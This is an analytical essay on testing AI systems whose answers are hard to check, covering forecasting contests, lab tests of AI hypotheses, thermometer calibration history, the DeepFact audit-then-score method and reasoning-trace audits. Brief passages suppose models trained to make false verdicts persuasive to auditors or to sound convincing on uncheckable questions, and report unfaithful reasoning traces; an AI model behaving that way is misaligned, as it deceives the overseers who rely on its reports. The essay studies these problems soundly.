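In late 2026 the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions, and may have caught up. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare the two. In spring 2026, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and scored them against the professionals' combined forecasts, using a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had trailed by 20.03 points per question.

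*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 0.26 points the following season, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. These results don't prove that the teams are equal, because the spring interval was wide enough to include a real lead for either side.

The evidence from ForecastBench, a rolling set of forecasting questions, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) says that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by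 Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams.

Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had beaten the prices they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not beaten them either. A system that repeats a good market price will get a good Brier score without reasoning about the event, so a test of reasoning should withhold the price or measure what the system adds to it.

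AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons.

Developers can get faster results by *backtesting*, which means asking a system to predict past events while hiding later information from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus distrusts claims based on this method because the hidden information often leaks. For example, a search for old news may return an article that someone edited after the event, which can reveal the outcome the system is supposed to predict.

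### Hypotheses in the laboratory

Experiments provide a similar check on scientific ideas. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested suggestions from Google's AI Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. The researchers asked it how liver scarring depends on changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three targets: the HDAC enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. For comparison, one researcher chose two other targets from the published literature.

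The team grew tiny liver-like structures from human stem cells and gave them both a protein that causes scarring and a drug. A fluorescent label showed how much scarring developed, and a dye showed whether the drug was killing cells. Three drugs that had reduced scarring in earlier work did so again, so the set-up could detect a drug that works.

One HDAC drug and all three BRD4 drugs, which act against two of the AI's three targets, blocked the scarring at doses that did not poison the cells. The drug against the third target, DNMT1, failed and was toxic. The drugs against the researcher's two targets did not reduce scarring.

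This is good evidence for the two successful hypotheses, at least in this kind of tissue, but weak evidence that the AI chooses targets better than a scientist does. If two of the five targets were always going to work and the AI had picked three at random, it would have picked both good ones 30% of the time. BRD4 also had more chances to succeed, because it was tested with three drugs and the researcher's targets with one each. Because the comparison used other targets, it can't show whether the researcher would have thought of HDACs or BRD4 himself. Guan and colleagues point out that many drugs that looked promising before human trials have failed in them.

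Laboratories test only a few of the ideas that an AI system produces, so its failures can go unseen, like those of the worthless remedy. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 203 research goals and measured its progress by ratings from its own internal tournament. They report laboratory evidence from three areas of biomedicine. In one, the system's explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a finding that the researchers had made but not yet published. This checked the system against a known answer that it had not been given, but on only one question.

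Another area was leukaemia. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that experts guided this work and chose which experiments to prioritise. That is a sensible way to look for drugs, but it makes the system's own performance hard to measure. Suppose 10 of the system's 100 ideas are good, and experts pick five to test, of which four succeed. The 80% success rate would mostly reflect the experts' judgement. To measure the system, a laboratory would have to test a random sample of its ideas, and test scientists' ideas in the same way for comparison.

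Accurate predictions can also come from a bad explanation, as Carnot's did. In *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran computer experiments on 26 open scientific problems and proposed mechanisms to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy with its mechanisms, nearly the same as human scientists did with theirs (48.8%). But its mechanisms supported only 29.4% of the scientific insights on the researchers' list, against 69.7% for the human ones, and on 10 of the 26 problems they broke a basic constraint of the field. Two AI judges assessed the insights and constraints. The list of insights drew partly on what human scientists had learned from their own mechanisms, which favours the humans.

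### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Suppose a model completes 300 checkable tasks without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of doing this, or about 4.9%. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need 3,000 trials without an error. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester notices every error. If she notices only half of them, the limit after 300 trials doubles from 1% to 2%. Her 300 tasks must also be a random sample of the tasks she wants to know about, because the limit applies only to new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

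Uncheckable tasks can't be in that sample. Suppose a law firm can check 80% of the questions it gives a model, and the model passes 300 of those without a failure. It may still be wrong about every question in the other 20%. The trials can therefore only put the error rate for the whole workload below 20.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%). A million more trials on the checkable questions would lower that limit only to about 20%.

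There are also reasons to expect the model to do worse on questions that can't be checked. Often they can't be checked because they are hard. And if the developers trained the model on correct answers where they had them and on human approval elsewhere, it may have learned to answer the checkable questions correctly but only to sound convincing on the rest.

The firm needs evidence that connects the two groups. The best evidence comes from paying specialists to check a random sample of the hard questions. If they spend a week on each of 60 questions and find no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate on hard questions below 5%, with 95% confidence. This works when the hard questions can be checked but checking every one would be too expensive. Some mathematical arguments also become checkable once someone translates them into a formal proof.

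If testers can't check even a sample of a model's answers to some kind of task, they can measure how its accuracy changes on checkable tasks that are increasingly similar. If a model forecasts as accurately six months ahead as one week ahead, testers have some reason to trust its forecasts at eight months, whereas a steady decline in accuracy over that range would be a reason not to. Neither result is much evidence about forecasts fifty years ahead.

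Testers can also use a substitute world in which the answers are available. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to use Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can score a forecast of what the decision causes. They can't rerun a real election to find out what the other party would have done to the economy. The real world is harder to predict than the game, but researchers might still learn how much less accurate a system is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. Collins's question about the electrostatic pulses applies here too, since the game is useful only if it resembles the real task in the ways that matter.

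The record of earlier extrapolations is also evidence, and here it gives reasons for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute had found about a year before that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Leading human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, despite good records elsewhere. Some experts think these errors are less damning than they look, because the questions are so closely related that the errors may amount to a single mistake. But the same argument weakens good records, since three hundred correct forecasts about one election are much weaker evidence than three hundred about unrelated events.

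### Late and disputed outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. A company that waits until 2036 to score a forecast will learn about a model it has probably stopped using. Rescher's focus on methods helps a little, because the company can track how well its way of building and testing models has worked over several generations of models. In the meantime, consistency checks can expose some bad forecasts, but passing them doesn't confirm that a forecast is good.

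Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can be worse than waiting. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 events will happen by 2036, and 30 of them will. By 2031, 15 have happened, so 15 questions have resolved as "yes" and 85 remain open. A model that gave every event 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 on the resolved questions, and one that gave every event 30% has a score of 0.49. In 2036 their final scores will be 0.57 and 0.21, which makes the second model much better. Testers can avoid this error by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier. Short-term questions will still dominate the early results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticizes ForecastBench for this, because the questions that had resolved were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

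Forecasts can also change what happens. If a model predicts that a country will default and the country's lenders agree to a rescue because of the warning, the forecast scores badly even though it was useful. The tester would need to know what would have happened without the forecast, which is another causal question.

Waiting for outcomes doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as success. Suppose a court uses a model to recommend sentences, and reoffending falls by 10% because prisoners stay in jail twice as long. People can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the model reasons well about punishment. Dewey thought that people could revise their aims as well as their methods in light of the consequences. The court might see that longer sentences harm prisoners' children and decide that it had set the wrong goal. But the outcomes don't determine how to weigh that harm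 against the crimes prevented.

Testers can at least stop developers from choosing the measure of success after seeing the results. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of looking good on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of looking good on at least one. The court could name its measures in advance and publish each result separately, so that people who care more about mercy and those who care more about deterrence can judge the same evidence.

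## Correcting the standard with the system it tests

A court that names its measures of success in advance may still discover later that one of them was bad. Testers then have to correct the standard while using it, sometimes with help from the systems it is meant to judge. Scientists did much the same with temperature, and hardly anyone now doubts their thermometers, even though the method sounds circular.

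### How to tell whether mercury expands evenly

Liquids mostly expand as they get warmer. An instrument maker can put a tube of liquid in freezing water and mark its height as 0, put it in boiling water and mark its height as 100, and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. The equal parts stand for equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids give different answers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the 2004 book of that name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, lists readings in °C from three thermometers in the same conditions:

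| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, you would compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature at many points, which requires a thermometer you already know is right. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe directly from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y). But testing the law requires values of X, which we can get only through the law.

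Even the thermometer's two end points were hard to establish. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that in 1776 the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. Air pressure explained part of the disagreement. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan who studied thermometers, shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. The temperature of steam at standard pressure turned out to be steadier than that of the boiling water.

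De Luc also tried to find the best thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C should settle at 50°C, so he compared each thermometer's reading with the calculated temperature of a mixture. At a calculated 40°C, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Measuring how much heat water takes per degree would have settled the matter, but that also requires a thermometer.

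### From sensation to numbers

In *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, Isaac (2019) retells Chang's history as a series of steps. People begin with how hot things feel. They notice that the liquid in a tube tends to rise when things feel hotter, so they build a *thermoscope*, a tube without a scale. The thermoscope is ordinal, meaning it can show which of two things is hotter but not by how much.

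People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with sensation, but later used them to correct it. Caves, for instance, feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. It was reasonable to trust the thermoscope, because we can tell that sensation is less reliable without knowing the true temperature. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Two thermoscopes treated the same way soon agree.

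Adding fixed points and a scale turns a thermoscope into a thermometer. This brings back the assumption that the liquid expands evenly, which Isaac says nobody could check without another way of knowing the temperature.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault used an easier test. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that should make no difference. Chang calls this *comparability*. Testing for it requires no theory of heat, only the principle that a real physical property has at most one value in a given situation.

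Mercury thermometers gave different readings depending on their glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C. But when Regnault filled two air thermometers to different densities, their readings stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

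Regnault's air thermometer included a mercury thermometer, which he used to find the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes. According to NYU's notes, Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error in its temperature would hardly change the result, and that mercury was fairly accurate at the temperatures involved. Regnault could use a standard he was about to reject because he used it only where its errors had little effect on the result.

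Comparability is a consistency check, so passing it didn't prove that air thermometers were right. If air of every density expanded slightly faster at high temperatures, all air thermometers would be wrong by the same amount and still agree. NYU points out that Regnault never established that air expands evenly. He was also lucky to get a clear winner, since two types of thermometer might each have passed his test while disagreeing with each other. When he compared air with another gas, the readings were almost 3°C apart at 320°C.

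### Progress or drift

Chang calls this method *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast, introducing an interview with him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. The method resembles reflective equilibrium, but each round also adds new measurements.

In an example from NYU's notes, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in also warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, he needed a vessel already at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

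Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 40°C, and warming the vessel by a degree takes a tenth as much heat as warming the fluids by a degree. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the mixture settles at 40.9°C. Starting the vessel at 40.9°C gives 40.1°C, and a third round gives 40.0°C. Each round removes ten elevenths of the error the vessel causes but none of the thermometer's own error, so an experimenter using De Luc's mercury thermometer would end up with a reading of 38.6.

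Repetition can also make things worse, as majority-vote training does when a model's most common answer is wrong, so we need a way to tell progress from drift. Chang counts a change as progress if it improves a feature that people generally value in knowledge, such as consistency, simplicity, scope or the ability to predict new phenomena. He doesn't think we can judge progress by closeness to the truth, because we have no way to check that.

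Some of these virtues are too easy to achieve. The model that answered 0 to every question was perfectly consistent, and its theory of the world was very simple. Isaac's requirement that methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same value is harder to meet. Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan based his estimate on the electric charge of oil drops and treated the jiggling as noise. They got similar numbers, although neither method assumed the number in advance. Isaac concludes that such agreement reveals a stable feature of the world, even if our theory of what that feature is turns out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a similar requirement that results agree across instruments, environments and models, so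 that we can attribute them to the object rather than the apparatus.

The methods don't each have to be well established. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU, Chang thinks each of the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred was as poorly established as the clay method, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

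So a revision has good support when it also brings the standard into closer agreement with the results of methods that had no part in proposing the revision. If the only support is approval from the system that proposed it, the revision may well be drift.

### Audit-then-score

AI systems now write long research reports by searching the web and combining what they find. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a specialist may need hours to check a hard one. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, wanted to test programs that check such reports automatically. They needed an answer key that labelled each claim as supported by the scientific literature, contradicted by it or inconclusive. They doubted that experts could write a reliable one, so they let the programs under test challenge it. The procedure, *audit-then-score*, works like this:

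1. Experts label each claim and write down their reasons. This is the first version of the key.
2. A program, the *challenger*, labels the same claims.
3. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
4. An *auditor*, who may be an expert or another AI agent, compares this with the reasons on record and changes the key if the challenger has the stronger case.
5. The tester scores the challenger against the new version of the key.

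Models had already helped people find faults in mathematics and coding benchmarks, but here revision is a permanent part of the test.

If a challenger disagrees with the key on 20 of 100 claims and the auditor accepts 12 of its challenges, its score rises from 80% against the old key to 92% against the new one. Accepted challenges can only raise the challenger's score, so even an auditor who decided each one by coin toss would raise it to about 90%. The tester needs to rescore earlier systems against the new key before comparing results, which is why Huang and colleagues want every result to name the version of the key. The auditor reviews only disagreements, and so misses any mistake the challenger shares with the key.

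### What the experts missed

Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published research in the fields they would be checking. Each expert wrote research questions, AI systems produced reports on them, and the expert picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, so there were probably only five experts.

The set included 143 hidden claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false. They made 120 of them by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by swapping two citations or changing "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. To know that such a claim was false, they only had to confirm that their change had made it false, rather than search the whole literature. The other 23 were narrow, true claims that they had checked against the cited source.

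Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. They then audited three challengers, each stronger than the last, without being told how good any of them was. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. (Huang and colleagues speak of four rounds because they count the one without a challenger.)

The experts' score of 60.8% shows that specialists often overlook planted errors, but not that they are wrong about 40% of what they read. Of the hidden claims, 84% were false, so somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts' main fault was accepting planted errors. If they were right about 22 of the 23 true claims, they caught 65 of the 120 false ones. In the rest of the test set, the final key counts only 27% of claims as unsupported, and an expert with the same error rates would judge about 84% of all the claims there correctly.

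A breakdown that matches the first audit shows how the key improved. The experts had got 56 hidden claims wrong. The challenger was right about 40 of these, and the experts adopted its verdict on 32. It was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had got right, and they switched to its wrong answer on 4. The experts corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, as expected when only disagreements lead to an audit.

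The experts also reviewed the same claims several times, which may account for some of the gain. A control group that spent the same time rechecking claims without a challenger would show how much.

Huang and colleagues could tell that the key had improved only because they had the hidden claims. Without them, the same revisions might just have made the key more like the challengers. The hidden claims serve the same purpose as the injected pulses did for Weber's critics, and again it matters how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The researchers based theirs on mistakes they had seen in real reports. Still, a good search can expose a planted error because the original source is right. The hidden claims can't show what happens when the literature itself is wrong, and Huang and colleagues accept that their checkers can only compare claims with published work.

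### The checker and its rivals

The challenger in the last two audits was the team's own program, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and then looks in each one for the details that decide the claim. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. Huang and colleagues compared it with other checkers on the finished key, counting "contradicted" and "inconclusive" together as unsupported:

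| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | not given |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | negligible |
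| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | negligible |

By the paper's figures, about 60% of the claims count as supported, so a program that accepted every claim would score higher than the bottom four. Those four look for short passages that settle a claim, and often reject the claim when they find none. GPT-Researcher accepted too many claims, roughly 550 of the 621.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage because the key already included corrections from its own successful challenges. SmolAgents had been the challenger in the first audit, but the other rivals never had a chance to dispute the key. Huang and colleagues skipped that step because no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. DeepFact-Eval had no part in setting the answers to those claims, so this result is a fair reason to think it is better than its rivals. But its 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher may be inflated.

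DeepFact-Eval also checked three older sets of claims. On SciFact, it matched the answer key 84.6% of the time. The researchers then rechecked only the disagreements, which could raise the accuracy estimate but not lower it, and put its true accuracy at 94.7%. The result on ExpertQA is more persuasive. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with that key on 90 of 200 claims, and experts relabelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict. They agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. However, the experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of its errors.

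### Persuasive challengers

A challenger that argues well for wrong answers could pull the key towards its own mistakes. Let s be the share of correct challenges that the auditor accepts and m the share of mistaken ones. Then:

change in correct answers = s × (claims where only the challenger is right) − m × (claims where only the key is right)

In the first audit, s was 32/40, or 80%, and m was 4/23, or about 17%. These rates were good enough to improve a poor key, but the same auditors could damage a good one. Suppose a key of 1,000 claims is 99% accurate, a challenger is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. On average, the challenger will be right on 9 of the key's 10 mistakes and wrong on 99 of its 990 correct answers. The auditors will then correct about 7 mistakes and introduce about 17.

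Huang and colleagues plan to hold an audit only when the challenger scores better than the current key on the hidden claims. They present this as a way to save money, but it also protects the key. A challenger that is more accurate than the key will be right more often than the key when the two disagree. Audits will then improve the key on average, as long as auditors accept correct challenges at least as often as mistaken ones. That condition could fail if developers trained a model to win audits and it learned to make false verdicts sound better than true ones. The rule also fails if the challenger beats the key on planted errors but not on ordinary claims.

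The hidden claims can reveal some of this damage, since a key that drifts may start to get them wrong. But there are only 143 of them, so by the rule of three even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of about 2%. They also detect only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The researchers showed the experts the hidden claims afterwards to confirm the answers, so any further rounds with the same experts would need new claims.

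Written reasons also let anyone who doubts a decision reopen it, because each label comes with the argument for it and each new version of the key comes with a list of changes. A persuasive model can still win a bad challenge, but the mistake is easier to find and undo. Huang and colleagues also warn that repeated updates can fit the key to the reasoning style and search habits of the challengers and auditors. They plan to have experts audit the key again whenever changes add up to more than 5% of its verdicts.

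Auditors need to be independent of the challenger, because an agent that tends to make the same mistakes will probably find the challenger's arguments for them convincing. Independence may become harder to ensure, because the plan is to leave most updates to AI agents. In a trial, three agents audited one another, and in every pairing the result was more accurate than the audited agent alone. But two of the three ran on GPT-4.1, and two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so they may share mistakes. Requiring a human and an agent to approve each change made little difference. It raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 86% to 88% after the second audit and lowered it by one claim, from 90.9% to 90.2%, after the third.

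To measure how easily bad arguments persuade an auditor, testers could write well-argued challenges that they know to be wrong, mix them in with the real ones, and count how many the auditor accepts.

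## Checking the steps of an argument

The experts who audited claims in research reports could reconsider a verdict because somebody had written down the reasons for it. A tester can examine a model's reasons too, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, many people who can't judge a 600-page proof as a whole can still tell whether line 40 follows from lines 38 and 39.

### Right answers for bad reasons

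A pupil simplifying 16/64 crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick works for 19/95 and 26/65, so he would get full marks on a test with those three questions. On 13/34 he would cross out the threes and get 1/4 again, but the right answer is about 0.38.

A wrong answer can be just as misleading. Suppose a model solves problems in 20 steps, gets each step right 98% of the time, and gets the answer wrong if it makes any mistake. If the mistakes are independent, it will answer only about 67% of the problems correctly (0.98²⁰). A tester who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the model made one mistake or misunderstood the whole problem.

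*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on proofs instead of answers. Most of the tasks use a very simple formal language, so a program can check each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% on MATH 500, a standard set of maths problems. On one of their proof-writing tasks, DeepSeek scored 49% and Gemini 94%. Two models with nearly equal scores for answers can therefore differ greatly in how well they justify a conclusion. The gap doesn't show that DeepSeek guessed its answers on MATH 500, because writing logical proofs in an unfamiliar notation is a different task.

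Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checking program ignores small slips in notation and reports the first serious mistake in each proof. Using it, they found that models often had a good plan for a proof but carried it out badly. A test that gave credit only for complete proofs would have given those models none for their plans.

### What counts as reasoning

Before judging a process, a tester has to decide what would count as reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define it as applying rules to beliefs and evidence, one step at a time:

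new belief = rule(old beliefs, new evidence)

In their terms, a step is *valid* if it applies one of the reasoner's rules exactly. It is *sound* if it is valid and the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are true by some outside check. They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner but doesn't work this way.

Logicians usually define validity more strictly, to mean that true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. The pupil who crosses out matching digits applies his rule exactly, so by Lawrence and Maasch's definition he reasons validly, though not soundly. Anyone who uses their definition therefore has to check both the rules and how closely the system follows them.

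*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search for a chain of ideas that connects a question to its answer, in which each choice of what to do next, and when to stop, must depend on what the earlier steps found. The paper contrasts this with *memorization*, which reproduces text the model has seen, and with what it calls *comprehension*, which relies on learned associations. One standard test includes a question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can choose "populated areas" just because it has learned to associate that phrase with "people".

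The same question can test different abilities in different models. Nwadike and colleagues suggest a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by habit.

These two definitions can conflict. A system that picks rules at random and applies them perfectly reasons validly by Lawrence and Maasch's definition, but it isn't searching in Nwadike and colleagues' sense. A mathematician who finds the right approach and then makes an algebra mistake has searched well but taken an invalid step. Test designers should therefore specify whether they are measuring how well a system chooses its steps or how accurately it carries them out.

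Some researchers doubt that the process always matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins using statistical associations that nobody understands. Her example is a good reason not to worry about the process when people can check the results, but it is less reassuring for unusual cases and high-stakes decisions, where Lawrence and Maasch think good test scores are least reliable.

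### An audit without a reference answer

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, describe an audit from July 2026 that looks for the support behind each statement in a model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes with its answer. It works roughly like this:

1. Split the trace into statements, and put the question and any facts it supplies at the start.
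2. For each later statement, take small sets of earlier ones and ask a language model how they bear on it. They may entail it, make it plausible, contradict it or do none of these.
3. Keep the links that provide support, but drop the weaker ones between statements that are far apart.
4. Work backwards from each statement. It is *supported* if some set of premises supports it and each of those premises has support too, all the way back to the question. It is *unsupported* if it has links but none of them leads all the way back. It is an *orphan* if it has no usable links.

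The audit also lowers the scores of contradicted statements. The language model labels only the individual links, and a fixed procedure combines the labels. Kohli and colleagues hoped this would stop the model from approving an argument just because it reads well.

They tried the audit on 40 real cases in children's urology. A small language model recommended the next step for each patient and explained why, and two physicians marked the 305 statements in its explanations. Statements that were wrong, inconclusive or only partly true counted as faulty. The published rates imply that the physicians accepted 160 statements and faulted 145. The table compares the audit with models that judged the statements directly:

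| Method | Good statements passed (of 160) | Faulty statements caught (of 145) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 152 | 30 | 0.340 |
| GPT-OSS-120B in the audit | 84 | 93 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 153 | 6 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-30B in the audit | 95 | 74 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 144 | 59 | 0.560 |

The balanced score is 2pq/(p + q), where p is the share of good statements the judge passes and q is the share of faulty ones it catches. A judge that passes nearly everything, as Qwen3-30B did, gets a low score.

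By this measure the audit is a large improvement for both open models. But 0.577 isn't very good, since tossing a coin for each statement would score about 0.5. With GPT-OSS-120B, the audit flagged 169 statements, of which 93 were faulty. A random selection of 169 would include about 80 faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 75 statements, and 59 of them were faulty. A hospital that most wanted to avoid missing faults might still prefer the audit, but it would have to accept many false alarms.

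On 100 solutions to Olympiad maths problems, the audit raised the scores of the two weaker open models and slightly lowered those of the two stronger ones. The best direct judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0.724, while the best version of the audit scored 0.676.

In the medical cases, orphans were four to seven times as common as unsupported statements, while in maths the two were about equally common. Kohli and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning tends to fail because models make plausible claims without tying them to the case. This is probably part of the explanation, but the audit may also treat true background knowledge as an orphan. For example, the fact that a certain drug thins the blood isn't derived from the patient's notes. This could also explain why the audit flagged so many good statements.

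The audit also can't detect a false starting point. Suppose a nurse misreads the scales and records a child's weight as 40 kg when it is really 14 kg. The notes say that the child needs 10 mg of a drug per kilogram and that each tablet contains 200 mg. A model writes:

1. The child weighs 40 kg and needs 10 mg per kilogram.
2. So the child needs 400 mg.
3. Each tablet contains 200 mg, so the right dose is two tablets.

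Each statement follows from the notes or from an earlier statement, so the audit should pass all three, and the child gets nearly three times the right dose. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't show whether a statement is true. Like other tests of coherence, the audit only checks how well the statements fit together.

If the model had made up the weight, the audit might have caught the mistake as an orphan. But the model that labels the links can make the same error as the model it checks. If both models treat it as true that antibiotics cure colds, the labeling model will accept "the child has a cold" as support for "the child needs antibiotics".

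### Whether the trace shows how the model got there

Suppose the pupil crosses out the sixes in 16/64, then writes in his working that he divided both numbers by 16. Each step is valid, but his working isn't *faithful*, because it doesn't show how he reached the answer. If he had written "I crossed out the sixes", his working would have been faithful but invalid. A tester therefore can't determine whether a model relied on the steps in its trace just by checking those steps.

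Several experiments suggest that models often write reasoning steps they don't use to reach their answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading open models on maths questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in the models' reasoning traces had hardly any effect on the answers, and cutting half the steps barely hurt performance.

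The same article reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model on wrong or irrelevant traces instead of correct ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before giving a correct solution. Kambhampati suspects that the extra text works like mumbling to jog your memory, which can help no matter what the words are.

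The first of these results is easier to explain away, because a step can describe what the model did and still make no difference to the answer. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice, for example, really does the second sum but would usually get the same total without it. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence, since a model that relied on its written steps should do worse when those steps are wrong.

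In 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly found that models often write a faulty step in a proof but reject the same inference when given it on its own. So even writing a step isn't good evidence that a model would accept the inference in another setting.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck disagrees, saying in Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But the text OpenAI released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A 2025 Apple study reported that reasoning models could fail completely under fairly simple conditions. Bubeck dismisses it, blaming the failures on a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have.

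He may be right about the newest models. The researchers the magazine interviewed agree that findings from small open models may not carry over to them. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces, so outsiders can't easily check.

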